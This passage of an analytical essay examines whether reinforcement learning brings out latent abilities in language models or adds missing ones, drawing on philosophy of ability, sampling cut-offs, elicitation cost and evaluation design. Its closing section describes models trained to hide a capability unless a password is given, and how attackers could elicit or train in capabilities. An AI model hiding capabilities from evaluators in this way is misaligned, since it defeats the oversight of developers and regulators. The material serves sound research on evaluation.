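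Defenders of the amplification view can reply that controlled tasks differ from real mathematics problems. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' rewriting task, the base model solved none of the hardest problems in 1,024 samples, but the researchers had chosen the rules, the pretraining data and the length limit. Such tasks usually have few routes to an answer, and a program can identify each step. Real mathematics problems often have many routes, and a large model has been trained on millions of worked solutions, so it may seldom encounter a composition that is new to it. If so, the situation in the controlled experiments rarely arises when developers train on ordinary problems.

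That reply is fairly strong for competition mathematics, where base models reach most of the solutions. It is weaker for program specifications and long agent tasks. Their solutions are less likely to appear in pretraining text, and two of the 2026 studies found gaps there that did not close. However, *AuXSpec* used at most a few hundred samples, and the agent study used small models. Repeating both studies with thousands of samples would show whether the base models eventually catch up, as they did on most of ProRL's puzzles.

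## Whether an exponentially unlikely behavior counts as latent or absent

More samples would give a more precise estimate of a base model's success probability, but they would not settle whether the behavior is latent or absent. Two researchers could agree that a model completes a certain deep composition once in a trillion attempts before training and nine times out of ten afterward, and still disagree about whether training brought out a latent ability or added a missing one.

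The disagreement is partly about what "ability" means and partly about what to expect from a model. Calling a behavior latent usually implies that it would take little effort to bring out, and calling it absent implies that it would take a lot. People have drawn the line between the two in at least five ways.

### Any positive probability

The loosest rule counts a behavior as latent if the base model gives it any probability above zero. Hardly anyone defends this outright. One LessWrong participant came close by arguing that a broad enough distribution contains any feasible solution, but conceded that this is only trivially true.

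The rule's advantage is that nobody has to choose a cut-off. It also has some basis in theory, because the optimal policy under a KL penalty rescales the base model's probabilities. Rescaling cannot raise a probability of zero, but it can in principle bring any other probability close to one.

The rule excludes almost nothing. Yuan and colleagues point out that any reasonable model would solve every problem if it had unlimited samples, and even an untrained network would qualify. Latent abilities would also depend on the sampling settings, since switching on top-p sampling would remove countless abilities without changing any weights.

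### Luck and ability

Philosophers have worked on a similar problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* discusses two examples that Anthony Kenny published in 1975. A hopeless darts player may hit the bullseye once in his life, but he cannot repeat it because he lacks the ability. Someone with a pack of cards can pick a card that is either red or black on request, yet may lack the ability to pick a red one on request, or a black one.

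Possibility works differently. Whatever happens must have been possible, and if it is possible to pick a red or black card, then it is possible to pick a red one or it is possible to pick a black one. Kenny concluded that ability is not a kind of possibility. If he is right, a positive probability is not enough for an ability, because it establishes only that success is possible.

Everyday speech is less clear about single occasions. It sounds wrong to say that a player cannot hit the bullseye on this throw but is about to hit it by luck. This is partly because people use "can" for both general and specific abilities. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet still has the general ability to serve. She has the specific ability only when she is in a position to serve, with a racquet, a ball and a court.

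Language models also need the right conditions to exercise an ability. Before GRPO, the model in the Boolean-circuit experiment may well have had the general ability to simplify long circuits and lacked only the specific ability to do so in 128 tokens. A success rate measured with one prompt and one length limit is direct evidence only about the specific ability.

On several philosophical accounts described by Kikkert (2022), a success counts as an exercise of ability rather than luck only if the agent would also have succeeded in slightly different circumstances. For a language model, these could include the same problem with other numbers, other wording or another random seed.

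*Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, describes a statistical version of the distinction between latent and absent behavior, taken from educational testing. A test-taker who has mastered all the skills a question needs answers it correctly with probability 1 − s, where s is the chance of a slip. One who lacks at least one of those skills answers correctly with probability g, the chance of a lucky guess. A single success rate cannot separate the two cases, because a rate of one in a million fits both a skilled test-taker who almost always slips and an unskilled one who almost never guesses right. The evaluator needs questions that change the chance of slipping without changing the chance of guessing right, such as shorter chains with equally long answers.

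Kenny's example extends to compositions. Suppose a better darts player hits the bullseye half the time. He will hit 20 in a row about once in a million tries. Each hit owes something to skill, but the full run takes so much luck that few people would say he can do it. If practice raised his accuracy to 99% per throw, he would manage the run 82% of the time, and it would be natural to say he had gained an ability. In this ordinary sense, training that makes a deep composition reliable adds an ability even if the model already had every primitive.

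### A sampling budget as the cut-off

Wang and colleagues call a model "fundamentally devoid" of a capability if it fails to produce a solution despite exhaustive sampling, which in their experiments means 128 attempts. They call a problem feasible if the model's success rate is at least 12.5%. At that threshold, eight attempts produce one success on average, which they consider enough to rule out lucky guesses.

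The practical argument for a sampling budget is that an output nobody will ever see affects no one. The exact budget matters little for deep compositions. If each step has even odds of success, drawing a thousand times more samples adds only about ten steps to the longest chain that sampling can reach. A computer that had drawn a trillion samples every second since the Big Bang would probably still not have completed a chain of 100 steps. The choice of budget can change whether a chain of 10 or 20 steps counts as latent or absent, but much longer chains count as absent under any realistic budget.

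A fixed cut-off gives results that are hard to accept for success rates close to it. A model with even odds at each step completes five steps 3.1% of the time and six steps 1.6% of the time. Wang and colleagues' cut-off of 2.3% falls between the two, so the model would lack the capability for six steps but not for five, even if the sixth step is no harder than the others. A fixed cut-off also doesn't account for success by chance. Someone who draws cards blindly gets a red one half the time, far above 12.5%, but has no ability to pick red cards.

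The sampling method can matter more than the sampling budget. In an earlier example, sharpening the distribution raised the success rate on a 20-step chain from one in a million to 98% without changing the weights. The ability would count as absent under ordinary sampling but reliable under the sharpened distribution. Whether a behavior counts as latent or absent therefore depends on the prompt, sampler and budget as well as the model.

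Wang and colleagues depart from the strict wording when they write that zero successes can mask a model's "underlying potential". Their explanation of why training works depends on that potential, which consists of steps the model already gets right some of the time. The two statements are compatible if "devoid" applies only to the whole task.

### A question about the model's state

Qu considers the question of whether reinforcement learning creates capabilities ill-posed in the abstract. Qu thinks it is better to ask what further training can achieve on a particular task from a model's current state, which experiments can answer.

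Qu also suggests a less arbitrary budget for judging the base model's successes, namely the number of samples that the training algorithm will draw. A training run with 150,000 attempts, roughly as many as in Yuan and colleagues' run, has a 95% chance of containing at least one success if the average success rate is one in 50,000. If successes are much rarer, the algorithm may have nothing to reinforce. The cut-off then marks a real difference in what training can do, although it varies between training runs.

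Models in the same measured state can respond differently to GRPO. Three of Qu's models looked alike on both measurements beforehand, but only one improved. Qu also places a solution that appears once in five attempts in the same regime as one that appears once in 100,000, while noting that the rarer one is far harder to find. Qu acknowledges that there is no principled way yet to set the boundaries between regimes.

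Qu's proposal only partly addresses whether a particular base model could already do a particular task. If the model performs every step but never completes the chain, it is in Qu's composition-limited regime, but that classification leaves open whether the model had the ability. Qu's framework is more useful for predicting the effect of training than for deciding what the model could do before it.

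### What the learned algorithm could produce

A participant in the LessWrong discussion proposed looking at the computation behind an output instead of its probability. The participant argued that a neural network can output any sequence of tokens, including ones that its learned algorithm cannot produce. For example, a network trained to work as a calculator still gives a tiny probability to answering "duck" when asked for 2 + 2. On this view, if something forced the network to give that answer, it would no longer be calculating, and its activity would be essentially random.

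The participant applied the same reasoning to whether P equals NP, an open problem in computer science. If someone obtained the solution from the year 3000 and forced Claude Sonnet 3.7, a 2025 model, to write it out token by token, this would not show that the model could have thought of it. Successes in a moderate number of samples come from unlikely but possible lines of thought, but in an astronomical number, such as a googol (10^100), some come from breakdowns of the model's learned algorithm. On this view, a behavior is latent only if the learned algorithm could produce it, and reinforcement learning selects the best of what that algorithm allows without changing its basic nature.

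This position explains why reinforcement learning works so much better on a pretrained model than on a random network, although both can output any text. The token-by-token comparison of SimpleRL models also fits this position, since the tokens that the trained model ranked highest were mostly already near the top of the base model's ranking.

Another participant replied that training may change the algorithm itself. Outcome rewards strengthen whatever computation led to a success. The next samples come from the changed model, so later rewards build on earlier changes. Over many rounds, the model may move away from what the original algorithm was likely to do, toward outputs that the network could previously produce only in principle. The participant added that the pass@k results are inconclusive, because a base model with more varied outputs could score higher at large k regardless of how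 training had changed the trained model's internal computation.

The reply shows that nothing inherent in outcome training confines it to the limits of the original algorithm. It doesn't show that such training often goes beyond them. The merged steps in the word-rewriting experiment may be an example, but the model had practiced the moves it merged, so a defender could say that the original algorithm already allowed the merged steps.

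The number of samples needed to see a behavior is also a poor guide to where an algorithm breaks down. A chain of 332 steps with even odds at each step succeeds about once in a googol attempts, yet every step in a successful attempt is something the model does half the time. By contrast, answering "duck" requires a single token that the calculator would almost never choose. Researchers have to examine the steps to tell the cases apart, and the rule might then count a chain of any length as latent. The rule is also hard to apply, because nobody has a full description of the algorithm a large language model has learned.

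### Succeeding when it tries

A traditional idea in philosophy is easier to test. According to the conditional analysis, a person is able to do something if she would do it if she tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes well-known problems with this analysis. A good golfer can miss a putt that she had the ability to make, so one failed attempt does not disprove an ability. Someone with a severe aversion to red candy might eat it if she tried, but be psychologically unable to try, and it seems wrong to say that she is able to eat it.

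Philosophers have adapted the analysis to language models. In their version, a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds when it tries under some set of conditions, such as a prompt and a sampling method. They say a model is "trying" when its output is best explained as an attempt at the task, and they do not assume that models have intentions.

An evaluator can identify attempts by changing the question. If a model is adding, its answer should change when the numbers change and stay the same when only the wording does. A model told to answer 57 to everything will be right about 23 + 34, but it will also answer 57 to 24 + 34. The evaluator discards such outputs and measures how often the remaining ones are correct. This excludes lucky successes and does not count a refusal as a failed attempt.

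The test needs adjusting for long chains. A model with a 50% chance of getting each of 20 steps right gives a different final answer almost every time, even to the same question, so an evaluator relying on the test would conclude that the model was not attempting the task. An evaluator who read the intermediate steps would see that it was. The model would still lack the ability to complete the chain, because it would rarely succeed when it tried.

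A model that almost never tries raises the same problem as the red candy example. One proposed fix requires that the attempt be practically available to the model, which depends on the total probability of the texts that count as an attempt. This raises the earlier question of how improbable is too improbable, but about starting the task instead of finishing it.

In the same account, a fine-tuned model counts as a new model, but if very little fine-tuning produces a behavior, that is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. On this view, the amount of computation needed could measure how hard the ability is to bring out.

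### Reporting the cost

Donoway and colleagues note that a latent ability and an absent one can look identical in a model's behavior. A researcher can report how much it takes to produce the behavior by a stated method, instead of choosing a label from behavior alone. The measure could be bits of training information, program length or, as in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, the number of trained parameters.

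Across mathematics, translation and instruction following, Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that strong performance often took programs of megabytes to gigabytes after pretraining, but less than a kilobyte after post-training. These lengths can be compared without deciding at which one the ability came into existence.

Donoway and colleagues use simple models to explain why a language model can learn some behaviors from so few examples. Reasonable replies to "What is 2 + 2?" include "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2". A model that can give all three may need just one example to learn which kind of reply the user wants. A task with many separate parts takes more examples. If each example shows one of 25 unfamiliar functions at random, a model needs about 95 examples on average to see every function at least once.

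*Bits That Count* reports that, on tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning, bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar level. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge. Model size can also matter. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuning on 29 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 made a 32-billion-parameter model much better at reasoning, while versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse.

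The main weakness of measuring how much training a behavior requires is that the result depends on the training method. Donoway and colleagues state that two training algorithms can give different values of excess description length for the same model and data. They regard this as a feature, because algorithms differ in how efficiently they learn. For deep compositions, the differences can be extreme, as the earlier comparison between checking only final answers and checking every step showed. Researchers therefore have to name the method they used, and a high figure shows only that this method required a lot of training. Someone may later find a method that requires less.

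Averages can also hide a large change in a rare behavior. Suppose deep chains make up 1% of the test questions, and training saves 20 bits on each of them and none on the others. The average saving is only 0.2 bits per question, even though the model has gone from almost never solving the chains to solving them reliably. Learning the answer format can also distort the average, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens of the answer.

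### Three equally rare successes

The three imaginary models that each complete a 20-step task once in a million attempts show how much the choice of rule matters. The chaining model has a 50% chance of getting each step right, the guessing model writes 20 random bits, and the dormant model does the task almost perfectly when it starts but rarely starts.

| Rule | Chaining model | Guessing model | Dormant model |
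|---|---|---|---|
| Any positive probability | latent | latent | latent |
| Found within 1,000 samples | absent | absent | absent |
| Qu's two measurements | steps unreliable, no solutions found | steps missing, no solutions found | steps reliable if the test triggers the skill, no solutions found |
| Learned algorithm could produce it | latent | absent | latent |
| Reliable when it tries | absent | absent | latent if some prompt triggers the skill |
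| Cost for 1,000 different problems | 20,000 bits by selecting whole answers, possibly far less by training the steps | about 20,000 bits | one short prompt |

A larger sampling budget would not separate the models, because several million samples would turn all three verdicts from absent to latent at once.

The three models differ most clearly in how much intervention they need to produce correct answers when there are many problems. The guessing model needs 20 new bits of selection for each problem. If a five-token prompt triggers the dormant model's skill, that same prompt works for all 1,000 problems and contains at most 83 bits, given a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The intervention the chaining model needs depends on why it makes mistakes. If it has learned the operations but applies them inconsistently, a reminder to work carefully may be enough. If it has only half learned a rule,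 it needs more training.

The dispute over deep compositions is mostly about models like the chaining model, for which two sensible rules give different answers. The learned algorithm can carry out every step of a correct solution, but the model does not reliably complete the task. If "ability" means completing the task reliably, as it does for the darts player, the model lacks the ability, and training can add it.

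However, the dormant model is a counterexample to the third premise of the argument for real additions, which is that a model did not already have a behavior if no practical amount of sampling would have produced it. The dormant model's skill could be so rare under the default prompt that a trillion samples would miss it, and the model would still have the skill. The premise is defensible only if it also requires that no prompt or other easy change would have brought the behavior out.

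### What failed sampling means for evaluation

Developers and regulators want to know what a model can do before its release. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, note that people have repeatedly brought out latent capabilities, sometimes long after a model's release. To test ways of finding them, they trained models to hide a capability unless the prompt contained a password. These are real versions of the dormant model. Sampling without the password may never reveal the capability, but anyone who knows the password can use it immediately.

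If heavy sampling never produces a behavior, that behavior is rare under the prompt and sampling settings used. This is useful to know about a deployed system whose users cannot change the prompt template, the sampler or the weights, but it is much weaker evidence about the model itself. For example, a model behind a filter that blocks every harmful answer can still produce those answers if someone removes the filter.

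A model's failure to produce a behavior under heavy sampling does not predict whether later training will succeed. In the Countdown experiment with withheld forms, GRPO led a model to use expressions that it had never used correctly in more than 10,000 attempts. But two of Qu's models started at zero and stayed there, even though they had practiced both operations separately.

This matters for safety because attackers may be able to train a model, especially if its weights are public. Donoway and colleagues argue that people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent capability, whereas teaching a missing one presents a higher and more predictable barrier. Their argument is reasonable when teaching requires many expert demonstrations. But a capability that sampling never finds may still take few resources to add by reinforcement learning, which needs no worked solutions if the attacker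 has a way to check answers and easier problems to train on. Yuan and colleagues used this method to improve accuracy on long chains with a fairly small training run.

Evaluators can learn more by testing shorter versions of a task. If a model has a 50% chance of completing each step, it completes two steps 25% of the time, four steps 6% and six steps 1.6%. A few thousand samples are enough to measure all three rates and estimate the per-step accuracy from them. To complete 20 steps half the time, the model would need a per-step accuracy of about 96.6%. The evaluator could then train the model briefly on the short versions and measure how far its accuracy moves toward that figure.

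Such a test could show that a model never completed the full task in 10,000 samples but completed it a third of the time after a training run of known size. If the model still failed after training, the result would be evidence only about that training method, and an attacker might have a better one. Some dangerous tasks may have no short versions that a program can check. For those, the evaluator would have to rely on prompts, supplied partial solutions and fine-tuning on demonstrations.
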